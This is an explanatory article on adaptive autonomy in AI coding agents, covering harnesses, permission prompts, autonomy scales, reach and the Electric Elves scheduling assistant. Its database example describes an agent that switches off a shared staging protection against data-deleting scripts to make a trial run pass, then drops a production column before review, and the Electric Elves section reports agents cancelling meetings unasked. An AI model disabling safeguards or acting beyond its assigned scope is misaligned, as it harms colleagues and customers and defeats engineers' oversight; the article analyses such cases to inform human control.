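# Adaptive autonomy in AI agents for engineering work, and how much control engineers keep

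## AI agents in a supervised engineering workflow

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a simulator. Engineers now give agents work they used to do themselves, such as changing code, running tests, configuring servers and operating simulation software. They supervise this work, sometimes closely and sometimes hardly at all. An agent's level of autonomy is how much it may decide and do on a given task without a person's approval. Autonomy is adaptive when that level changes with the task, the risk, the agent's track record, or its uncertainty about what the engineer wants.

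Most of the evidence comes from software engineering, where the basic arrangement is easiest to see. The same questions arise in mechanical, aerospace, chip and civil engineering, where a regulator may have to certify a design or a licensed engineer may have to sign it.

### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself produces only text. If an engineer asks it to remove a column from a database, it can write the right command, but another program has to run it. That program is the harness, the software around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. A tool call is one action that the agent requests, such as running a command or editing a file.

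The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the engineer's request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search for a word across the project's files. The harness checks that its rules allow the call, runs it, and adds the result to the model's next input. The model uses that result to choose its next tool call. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer, the engineer stops it, or it reaches a limit on time or cost.

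Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, define an agent as a computing system that pursues a goal by choosing and performing actions, with a language model at the centre of its decisions. They treat the model and the program code around it as one software system because the two together produce the agent's behaviour. They distinguish agents from fixed workflows, in which a developer who knows the subtasks beforehand writes them into a program that calls the model at set points. An agent suits work in which each step depends on the result of the last one. However, its path can vary from one run to the next, so an engineer cannot read it in advance as she could read a script.

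Code completion, the older kind of AI coding tool, proposes the next few lines while the engineer types, and she accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. She may accept carelessly, but each proposal appears in front of her before it enters the file, and the tool does nothing else. An agent acts between her instructions, and some of its actions don't change the code. A command can delete data and a file read can expose a password, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. An engineer supervising an agent therefore has to check both its code and its actions. The same product name can cover both kinds of tool. GitHub Copilot, for example, began as code completion and now has an agent mode.

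For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). These percentages are Anthropic's estimates about its own product, based on a model reading the transcripts and assigning each decision to the user or to Claude.

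### How many engineers use agents

AI agents are now common in software work, though estimates of their use vary with who is counting and what they count. The highest estimate comes from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Of more than 15,000 professional developers the company surveyed between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, but it reweighted its sample to offset respondents' familiarity with its products.

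Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, reports a lower figure. Its *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published in October, puts the share who use coding assistants or agents at 66%, a category broad enough to include code completion. A smaller survey of 1,100 people in April asked about agents alone. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used them at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Stack Overflow recruits volunteers for the annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent developers worldwide.

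Counting traces of agents in public code avoids relying on self-reports but has other problems. Amplifying (2026), a little-known firm that keeps an index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposals to merge a change into shared code) on the hosting site GitHub, with data as of December 1, 2026. It found a public sign of an agent on 17.8% of them. This probably undercounts agent work, since an agent can contribute to a change without leaving a sign. The sample also excludes companies' private code.

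When Stack Overflow asked about development with AI, 67% of respondents said they generated code in areas they knew, but only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Using AI to operate software may be becoming more common. In Anthropic's sessions, the share that consisted of operating software, including deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21% in seven months. These figures do not contradict Stack Overflow's, because Stack Overflow counted people and Anthropic counted sessions with a single product.

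### Removing a column from a customer database

An engineer might ask an agent, in one sentence, to remove the `fax_number` column from her company's customer database. The column holds numbers that customers gave years ago, and she believes that no program still reads it. The agent can access the company's code, the production database, and staging, a trial copy of the system where the whole team tests its changes.

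| Step | What the agent does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the code | Searches the project for `fax_number` and opens the files that mention it | Nothing, though any passwords in those files now reach the model |
| 2. Edits the code | Deletes the mentions from a customer form and an export function | Files in the engineer's own working copy |
| 3. Runs the tests | Starts the automated checks that come with the project | Usually nothing lasting |
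| 4. Writes the migration | Creates the script that will alter the database | One new file; the database stays as it was |
| 5. Opens a pull request | Proposes the edits and the script for merging | Colleagues can now see the change and comment |
| 6. Changes shared staging settings | Turns off a setting that blocks data-deleting scripts, so that a trial run can succeed | Everyone who tests on staging loses that protection |
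| 7. Applies the migration to production | Runs the script on the live database | The column and every number in it disappear |

The last step is a single command, shorter than any of the edits, but it is the only step that destroys customer data. "Unused" also means less than the engineer assumes, because the agent searched only one project. If the billing department has a program in another project that prints fax numbers on invoices, the tests will pass and the migration will succeed, but the invoices will fail. The staging change is a different kind of problem. It served the task, but the engineer never asked for it, and it affects people who aren't involved in the task.

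### Where a person can exercise control

Engineers first exercise control when they set the task, by wording the request and choosing what the agent can access. The engineer could have written "prepare the change and stop at the pull request". She could also have run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that holds only the files and systems the task needs. A model may misread an instruction, but an agent without the production password has no ordinary way to run step 7. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* compares limiting access in this way to giving a new employee a key to one office. It adds that the rule is easier to apply strictly to agents than to people, because engineers can start a fresh copy of the agent for each task with exactly the access that task requires.

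In plan approval, the agent reads the code, lists what it intends to do, and waits for the engineer to accept or reject the plan before starting work. Here the engineer could strike out the production step or mention the billing program, and corrections are easy to make because nothing has changed yet. But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. The staging change would probably not appear in it, because the agent turned the setting off only after its trial run had failed.

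While the agent is working, the harness can show a permission prompt, a request that the engineer approve or refuse one tool call before it runs. The permission mode she has chosen determines which calls trigger a prompt. In the example, a prompt is the only check that could come directly before steps 6 and 7. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. A prompt helps only as far as the engineer understands it. A request to run a migration shows her the command and perhaps the name of the database, but not the billing program.

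Engineers can interrupt an agent without waiting for it to ask them anything. They watch the output and stop the work when it goes wrong, as 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they did. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. So people seem to use interruption mostly for steering. It suits that purpose better because an engineer has time to notice the agent redesigning the whole customer form, whereas the command that drops the column may finish before anyone has read it.

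In code review, the engineer or a colleague inspects a finished change before it enters the shared code. The pull request shows the removed and added lines, and the reviewer accepts them, rejects them or asks for modifications. Someone is most likely to remember the billing program at this stage. But the review covers only what the pull request contains, and the staging setting isn't part of it. Review also works only if the agent waits for it. In the example, the agent opens the pull request and carries on, so by the time a reviewer objects the next morning, the data has already been deleted.

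Release means putting an accepted change into use. Many organisations do this gradually, starting with employees, volunteer testers or one percent of users, and then expanding if nothing breaks. Understanding AI lists gradual release, along with version control, automated tests and human review, among the safeguards that companies built against human error and can now apply to agents. Gradual release works well for the edited customer form but badly for removing the column, because all the users share one database and would lose the column at the same time. A careful team would release the code that no longer reads the column, wait some weeks for complaints, and then run the migration.

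Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Code is easy to roll back because a version control system such as Git keeps every earlier version. The database is harder, because a script that recreates `fax_number` produces an empty column, and the numbers can be restored only from a backup made before the migration ran. The staging setting takes a moment to restore once somebody knows about it. Until then, colleagues go on testing without the protection, and restoring the setting does not recover anything their scripts delete.

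### Approving everything and approving nothing

An engineer who wants full control could have the harness ask about every tool call. At Anthropic's average of ten actions per prompt, she would answer about ten requests for each instruction, many of them about reading files, and she might finish a job as small as this one faster by hand. The writer at Understanding AI had roughly this experience while testing Claude Code. He kept getting requests and often did not understand what the agent wanted to do or why. Constant approval removed most of the benefit of using the agent without giving him much control, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

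If the engineer approves nothing, she still sets the task beforehand and can review and roll back the work afterwards. But she loses control during the work, because steps 6 and 7 both take effect before anyone reviews them.

Understanding AI argues that this dilemma is milder than it appears, because engineers can supervise an agent without approving each step. They can let it work freely inside a sandbox, inspect the result, and discard it if it is bad. The article responds to a concern raised in 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that competition would push organisations to cut back on expensive human checks. This answer seems largely right for the first five steps of the example, provided that the sandbox confines the agent and somebody inspects the result. It helps less with the last step, because a migration is of no use until it leaves the sandbox, and a sandbox that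 contains only this project will not reveal that the billing program needs the column.

Most users settle somewhere between the extremes. In its April survey, Stack Overflow found that 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. In its annual *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, while 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions. Ease of verification also varies within a single task. The engineer can check the edits to the customer form in a few minutes. She may have to ask every other team to check that no program in the company reads `fax_number`, so the agent's freedom to edit the form gives her no reason to let it run the migration.

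## What a level of autonomy measures

A level of autonomy describes who decides what to do in a piece of work and who does it. An agent that recommends deleting `fax_number` but leaves the engineer to write and run the command neither decides nor acts. If the agent writes the command and waits for her approval before running it, the engineer decides and the agent acts. An agent that runs the command as soon as it has written it does both. Researchers have ranked such arrangements on numbered scales since the 1970s, but the scales measure different things, so the same arrangement can rank high on one and low on another.

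### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) presents the best-known scale, which has ten levels and was devised for people who remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table uses later researchers' shorter wording, and its last two columns apply the two questions to each level.

| Level | What the computer does | Who decides | Who acts |
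|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Person | Person |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Person | Person |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Person | Person |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Person | Person |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Person | Computer |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Computer, subject to veto | Computer |
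| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Computer | Computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Computer | Computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to | Computer | Computer |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Computer | Computer |

At level 5 the computer starts to carry out actions, and at level 6 it also decides on them, leaving the person only a veto. At levels 7 to 9 the computer does both, and the levels differ only in how much it tells the person. The steps between levels are therefore very unequal. Moving from level 4 to level 5 lets the computer change things in the world, while moving from level 8 to level 9 only lets it leave a question unanswered. In a coding tool, a tool call that needs the engineer's permission is at level 5. An agent that runs commands without asking and lists each one on the engineer's screen is at level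 7.

### Why one number can mislead

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later split up the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided the work of a person and a machine into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. They rated each function separately, because a system can automate one almost completely and leave another to the person.

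In the database example, the agent acquires information when it searches the project for `fax_number`, and analyses it when it concludes that nothing else needs the column. Both functions are almost fully automated, because the agent performs them without the engineer. The other two functions are deciding to drop the column and running the script. If the engineer gets a permission prompt before the script runs, the decision is at level 5, which on its own makes her control look firmer than it is.

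Suppose she first searches all the company's projects herself, and is then asked to approve the same command at the same prompt. The decision is still at level 5, but she now knows about the billing program and would probably refuse. Separate ratings for the four functions can distinguish these cases, unlike a single number for the whole task.

Some experimental evidence indicates that the effects of automation depend on which function the computer takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people performed a control task under changing conditions. The experimenters varied how person and computer divided four jobs: monitoring, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Automating implementation improved performance during normal operation, but when the automation failed, people who had not been implementing the actions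 themselves recovered less well. Because this was one laboratory task, long before language models, the results are only weak evidence of how large any such effect would be among software engineers.

Four ratings are hard to compare, and researchers have partly gone back to one number. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, uses a single "degree of automation". This rises when the machine takes over a later function, such as deciding, which comes after analysing, and also when it takes over more of the same function. A single number makes it easier to pool experiments, but an engineer who wants to know what she has and hasn't checked would need the separate ratings. Researchers also disagree about how much the four functions help a designer. Kaber had raised doubts about their use in design, and Wickens defended them in *Automation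 Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), though he claimed to answer only some of those doubts.

### Five roles for the user

The scale that recent work on AI agents cites most readily bases its levels on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five roles the user can have and the controls an agent must offer for each role's label to apply.

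| Level and role | How the work proceeds | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the work and calls on the agent for help | She manages the plan, and the agent acts only when she invokes it or approves the action |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks | She can take over the agent's work, hand it back and edit the results, and both can see the progress |
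| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for her knowledge and preferences | She can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | She approves or refuses, and can set beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes all the decisions | She can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch |

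The table shows what the user gives up at each step. A consultant may no longer be able to take over the work herself. An approver also loses her say over the plan, because at level 4 the agent shows her the plan only to inform her and starts without waiting for comments. An observer can only stop everything.

Coding agents don't always fit one row. An agent that works in the engineer's own folder may ask her only for occasional approval, which makes her an approver. But she can also open and rewrite any file in that folder at any time, which gives her a collaborator's control. Which role fits her best may also depend on how she uses that control, since an engineer who could take over but never looks at the work is in practice close to an observer.

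### Four kinds of authority

Both of these scales start from a task that already exists. An agent can also create tasks, as when it decides that a trial run on staging would be useful. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, cover this by asking which kinds of authority an agent holds. A metamodel is a template for describing how teams work. This one comes from the universities of Tampere and Jyväskylä in Finland, and it distinguishes four kinds:

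- executing a task;
- decomposing a task into subtasks;
- initiating a task that nobody has triggered;
- reconfiguring the collaboration, for example by changing who takes part, the order of the work or the rules that constrain it.

The levels of autonomy run from AL0 to AL4. Neither a passive tool (AL0) nor an assistant that only makes suggestions (AL1) has the authority to carry out tasks, break them into subtasks or reconfigure the collaboration. A delegated executor (AL2) may carry out tasks that a person has set and bounded. A proactive actor (AL3) may also break up its task and start subtasks within the assigned scope, though a person still approves critical decisions. An autonomous orchestrator (AL4) may do all this and also reconfigure the collaboration.

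Hasan and colleagues treat the level as dependent on the task, its context and the pattern of collaboration, so the same agent can have different levels on the same day. Their example is a tool in which several AI agents help a person write and rank the requirements for a piece of software. While one agent drafts the requirements, the agents that play the developer and the tester only make suggestions, which puts them at AL1. When the requirements are ranked, those two agents are at AL2 because each produces its own list that counts towards the result, although their abilities have not changed.

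This is a proposal with one worked example. Hasan and colleagues have not yet specified which features of a task or context determine the level, and they plan case studies to test whether the categories suit other work. Nobody yet knows whether two engineers would rate the same agent at the same level.

### Capability and reach

A level of autonomy measures what an agent is permitted to do, which can be less than what it is capable of doing well. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate the two separately, on five-point scales, for agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. One system finds and repairs gaps in the data that drilling sensors send. They judge it capable of doing this by itself (capability level 4), but the company permits it to work only under supervision (autonomy level 3), because unsupervised repairs could corrupt data that other systems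 depend on. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of carrying out tasks (capability level 3) but is permitted only to advise (autonomy level 2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. These examples are a company's descriptions of its own decisions, and they show that the distinction is usable in practice, but not that it has prevented any accidents.

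Other writers use "autonomy" for a kind of capability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, defines it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. So a company that calls its new model more autonomous may mean that the model can work longer without help or that users now let it do so.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability, but their proposed method for measuring autonomy confuses the two. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its score falls short of a chosen threshold, a person gives it a little help, then more in each further round, and the amount of help it needs to pass determines its level. An agent that passes alone gets level 5, but passing alone shows only that it is capable of working without help. Its developer may still have built it to ask before every command, which would make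 its autonomy low by their own definition.

Reach is also separate from autonomy. It covers the tools and data an agent can access, and whether the effects of its actions can be undone. Feng and colleagues call it agency. Their example of an agent with high autonomy and very little reach is one that can use only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching.

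In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) rate reach on its own five-level scale. At level 1, the agent works only on text it is given. At level 2, it has safe local tools, such as a sandbox for running code, and at level 3 it can read outside sources. At level 4, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. At level 5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments or updates to official records.

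Safin and Balta stress that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, and that approval does not change this. If the engineer approves the migration, the fax numbers still can't be recovered. She could instead have the script rename the column and delete it a month later. The agent's autonomy would stay the same, but its reach would shrink, because anyone could restore the column during that month by changing the name back.

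### One agent that never asks and one that always asks

Two imaginary agents show why autonomy and reach need separate measures. Both run the same model, so they are equally capable. Agent A never asks for anything but can edit only a scratch copy of the code, which holds no live passwords. Agent B asks the engineer to approve every step but holds the password to the production database.

On every scale that measures only autonomy, A ranks above B. A is at level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and B is at level 5. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the engineer is roughly an observer of A and an operator of B. B ranks higher on Safin and Balta's scale of reach, where it is at level 5 and A is at level 2.

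If A makes a bad mistake, the engineer deletes the copy and loses some time, but if she approves a bad command from B, customers' data may be gone. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something risky has risks close to those of an agent that needs none. That overstates the similarity a little, since she can refuse B's command and nobody would be there to refuse A's. A can also do harm once somebody merges its code.

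Zheng and colleagues use a scale of permitted autonomy at ExxonMobil. At its level 3, a person supervises the agent, and each action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the harm. A could qualify because its actions are reversible, and B because a person approves them. Including reversibility makes the level a better guide to overall risk, but it also means that two agents that need entirely different precautions can get the same level.

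Safin and Balta consider arrangements like A and B both workable, and think an agent with high autonomy and wide reach is the hardest to deploy. They reason that a person has fewer chances to catch an autonomous agent's errors, so somebody must limit what those errors can affect. This is plausible, but they describe the trade-off only roughly and don't measure it.

### The database example on two scales

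Other autonomy scales include Synopsys's levels for chip design and the Endsley and Kiris scale, which a Microsoft survey used. Two are enough to show how much depends on the choice of scale. Suppose the engineer's harness asks her before running any command that touches the production database. It runs everything else without asking and lists each call on her screen.

| Step | Sheridan and Verplank | Hasan and colleagues |
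|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the code | 7: acts, then informs her | AL3: a subtask the agent chose |
| 2. Edits the code | 7 | AL3 |
| 3. Runs the tests | 7 | AL3 |
| 4. Writes the migration | 7 | AL3 |
| 5. Opens a pull request | 7 | AL3 |
| 6. Changes shared staging settings | 7 | AL4: changes a rule that constrains the work |
| 7. Applies the migration to production | 5: acts only if she approves | AL3: a subtask with human approval of a critical decision |

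The scales agree for the first five steps. These steps fit Hasan and colleagues' rough conversion, in which AL3 corresponds to levels 6 and 7 on the older scale and AL4 to levels 8 to 10.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale and the metamodel rate step 6 differently. The scale puts turning off the protection on staging at the same level as reading a file, because in both cases the agent acts and then reports it. Under the metamodel's definitions, it is the agent's most autonomous action of the day, because the setting is a safety rule and the agent has changed the conditions under which it and everyone else works. Nobody meant to give the agent that authority, but the harness gave it by default by letting the call run.

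At step 7, the disagreement is in the other direction. The permission prompt lowers the step from level 7 to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, below the range the conversion predicts for AL3. The step stays at AL3 in the metamodel because the agent still came up with the subtask, and that level already includes a person approving critical decisions.

The older scale is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether she will get a chance to say no, and the metamodel is more useful to one who worries that the agent will take on work nobody gave it. Neither shows that step 1 changes nothing while step 7 destroys data, so she also needs a measure of reach. Under Feng and colleagues' roles, she would be an approver throughout, and that label would not show that her conditions for approval covered production but left out staging.

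### Whether a higher level is better

A common objection to all these scales is that people treat the highest level as the goal. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that readers had taken the published descriptions of the levels more seriously than expected.

The usual reply is that a level is a design choice for each task. Feng and colleagues argue that a capable model can be useful at any of their five levels. They recommend the operator's role for high-stakes work that needs expertise and for people learning a skill. The approver's role suits work with many small decisions in which an error does little harm. They see few good uses for level 5, mainly closed environments and tasks in which a user's intervention demonstrably makes the result worse. On this view, the engineer might reasonably be an approver while the agent edits the customer form and an operator when the same agent works on the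 migration.

This reply is right about what the levels mean, but even people who accept it can find it hard to stop treating a higher level as the next step. Hasan and colleagues write that a team's method can evolve toward "increasingly autonomous AI-first teamwork". Zheng and colleagues call the gap between capability and permission a deliberate choice, but also describe their advisory system as built to advance to higher levels in stages. A team may have good reasons to advance in a particular case, such as better checks on the agent's output, but the numbering of the levels is not a reason to do so.

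Critics also object that using a single ladder means assuming a person must lose control whenever a machine does more. Treating the level as a design choice doesn't answer this, because the designer is still choosing a level on the same ladder. Separating autonomy from reach does more to answer it. Agent A in its scratch copy is at or near the top of every ladder of autonomy, and the engineer can still throw away everything it has done.

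## What makes autonomy adaptive

Autonomy is adaptive when its level can change while the agent is in use. An engineer can instead choose a level once and leave it there, as she might with the production prompt in the database example. Adaptive arrangements differ in who may change the level, what triggers the change, and how quickly it happens.

### Who changes the level, and when

In a human-initiated change, a person raises or lowers the level of autonomy. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot, whose level of automation the pilot can adjust at any time. An engineer does the same when she changes her coding tool's permission mode. In a system-initiated change, the agent or its harness adjusts the level, for example when a harness begins to ask for approval because the agent has made several mistakes. Human-factors researchers call automation "adaptable" if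 the person changes the level and "adaptive" if the system does. Adaptive autonomy in the wider sense covers both.

Whether a change is system-initiated depends on who decides when it happens. If an engineer writes a rule in March and the harness applies it in June without consulting her, the system initiated the change, even though she wrote the rule. A system can also propose a change and wait for the person to agree. The person then makes the decision, although *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) points out that one older definition counts such a system as adaptive in the narrow sense.

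In *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) distinguish between being assigned a task and having authority over it. Authority includes the power to reassign the task, so an engineer who gives an agent an entire database job keeps authority over it if she can take the job back.

Almost anything the system or the person can observe can trigger a change in autonomy. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a report for the US Air Force, lists critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these. Most of these concern the person, because cockpit researchers mainly wanted to relieve overloaded pilots. For AI agents, the triggers usually concern the agent or its work.

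A system can also adapt without changing its autonomy. Feigh and colleagues list four things it can alter: who performs a function, when tasks happen, how the system communicates, and what information it shows. Only the first changes the level of autonomy. A harness that holds minor questions until the engineer has finished typing changes its timing but not what the agent is allowed to do.

### Four borderline cases

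The table applies the three questions to cases where people might disagree about whether autonomy is adaptive. A permission classifier (second row) is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls in place of a human approver.

| Case | Who changes the level | Trigger | Speed | Is it adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer switches off permission prompts | The engineer | Her judgement, or her impatience | At once | Yes, if she will switch them back on when the work calls for it |
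| A harness returns to manual approval after its permission classifier has blocked several calls | The harness | The number of blocked calls | Within a session | Yes |
| An agent asks because it is unsure | The agent | Its own uncertainty | Within one decision | Only if it hands over a decision it was free to make |
| A company raises its agents' limits after a good quarter | Managers | The agents' record | Over months | Yes, if a bad quarter would lower them |

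An engineer adapts the agent's autonomy to the risk when she turns off approval prompts while it edits a form and turns them back on before it touches the database. Another engineer who turns them off on her first day because they annoy her, and never thinks about them again, has only replaced one fixed level of autonomy with another, even though the same tool lets her adjust it.

The return to manual approval is system-initiated, since no person decides on it at the time. Some current coding tools have fallback rules like this.

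Questions from an agent are harder to classify, because an agent can ask one without giving up any control. If it asks "Which of the two customer databases do you mean?", it is requesting information and can still act on the answer without approval. A prompt that the harness always shows before a production command doesn't change the agent's level of autonomy either, since the agent never had permission to run that command alone. But if an agent is allowed to run a migration alone and instead asks the engineer whether it should, then waits for her answer, it has lowered its own level of autonomy for that decision.

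The company's decision is the slowest of the four changes and resembles an ordinary policy revision. It fits the definition only if managers review the limits regularly and are prepared to raise or lower them, since otherwise they have just chosen a higher fixed level.

A rule that requires approval only for production commands is also a borderline case of adaptive autonomy. The level of autonomy varies from step to step, but the engineer set all the levels before the work began. Feigh and colleagues would call this allocation static because nothing reassigns the work while the system is in use.

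### From adaptive aiding to adjustable autonomy

Research on adaptive automation began well before AI agents. In 1988 William Rouse described a programme of theory and experiments on what he called adaptive aiding, in which a computer varies the help it gives a person according to need. He grouped the questions a designer has to answer under principles of adaptation, which cover when the computer should step in, and principles of interaction, which cover how the person takes part in the change and makes sense of it. The later argument about who should change the level of automation is largely about interaction.

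Robotics and AI researchers developed related ideas under other names. "Adjustable autonomy" often refers to agents that vary their own autonomy by handing decisions to people or taking them back, though some writers also use it when people make the changes. In "mixed-initiative" interaction, either the person or the machine can begin a step, propose something or take over during the work. An engineer and an agent can work this way without changing the agent's permissions, for example if both suggest next steps and the engineer approves every command.

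### Asking, waiting and buying time

In the simplest form of adjustable autonomy, an agent either decides alone or hands the decision to a person and waits. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains how this went wrong in Electric Elves, an office assistant that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each researcher had an agent named Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give talks and order lunch. Friday often had to work out whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew best but might not answer, leaving the other people at the meeting waiting.

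In the first version, Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past answers. One set told it what to do and the other whether to do it without asking. When the rules told it to ask, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a time limit: if the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday acted alone. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock it failed in new ways:

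- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the time limit had forced it to decide.
- A Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
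- A Friday volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time limit had expired.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and schedule changes. They write H when the human has control, A when the agent has it, and D when the agent changes the schedule to buy time. Under H(5)A, the rule that failed, the agent asks the person, waits up to five minutes, then decides alone. A longer strategy for the meeting would run as follows.

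1. Friday asks its user whether he will attend.
2. It waits for a set time.
3. If he hasn't answered, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes and tells the others.
4. It waits again, because he may still answer.
5. If he doesn't, Friday decides.

The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision. To choose between strategies, the agent compares their expected utility, the average value of the outcome after allowing for how likely each outcome is. In slightly simplified notation, the expected utility is

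$$EU = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,[Q(t) - W(t)]\,dt$$

Here P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the cost of having made everyone wait until then. Quality includes the harm a wrong decision would do. For a strategy that gives the person until time T and then lets the agent decide, the formula splits into two parts:

$$EU_{HA} = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t) - W(t)]\,dt + \left(\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt\right)[Q_A(T) - W(T)]$$

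The first part covers cases where the person answers in time. The second multiplies the probability that she doesn't by the value of the agent's own decision, minus the penalty for waiting. Changing the plan carries a fixed penalty but postpones the deadline, which reduces the penalty for later waiting.

An invented example shows why the change of plan matters. Suppose the agent is ready to run the migration and the company has taken the customer database offline for it, so each minute of waiting loses 0.4 points. The engineer's decision is worth 10 points. There is a 60% chance that she replies after two minutes; otherwise she is in a meeting and replies after an hour. Postponing the migration to another night loses 1 point, but waiting after that loses nothing. The table gives the expected utility of four strategies in two cases: when the agent's own decision is worth 4 points, because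 a mistake would be easy to undo, and when it is worth −20, because the lost data could not be restored.

| Strategy | Easy to undo (4) | Impossible to undo (−20) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 4.0 | −20.0 |
| Ask and wait as long as it takes | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask, then decide alone after five minutes | 6.3 | −3.3 |
| Ask, postpone after five minutes, keep waiting | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The time limit is a sensible rule when mistakes are easy to undo. When they aren't, it does worse than waiting indefinitely, which is roughly what happened with the cancelled research meeting. Postponing is best in both columns because delay does little harm here. If the migration had to happen that night, the agent couldn't postpone it.

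Electric Elves used this reasoning for thousands of decisions over several months. Scerri and colleagues report that it decided sensibly throughout, though they were judging a system they had developed and used themselves. Users sometimes wanted guarantees, such as that control would pass to them in particular circumstances, so the developers let them forbid or require certain actions. The agent still changed its own level of autonomy, but within limits that a person had set.

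A coding agent could follow the same sequence, for example by working on the customer form while it waits for an answer about the database. The formula is harder to apply because it needs an estimate of how good the agent's own decision would be. Friday faced the same few decisions repeatedly, whereas a coding agent may face one with no close precedent.

### Brief returns to manual control

In some cockpit experiments, researchers changed the level of automation to keep the person attentive. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had participants fly a simulator for three 30-minute sessions. Participants controlled tracking and fuel by hand while automation handled the engine gauges, and they had to notice when the automation failed.

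In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes, regardless of performance. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring badly did so. The control groups left the gauges automated throughout. Everyone caught few failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, the first two groups caught significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was running again.

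These results support giving people some of the work back, but they do not favor any particular trigger, since a fixed schedule helped as much as a test of performance. Ruff and Calhoun's laboratory had also found that people supervising several simulated drones did better when the automation level followed their performance than when it stayed constant, but the benefit might have come only from a change of level catching their attention. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) therefore compared changes triggered by performance with changes triggered by elapsed time. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, with only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the performance-triggered group also had more changes of level, so the groups differed in more than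 the trigger.

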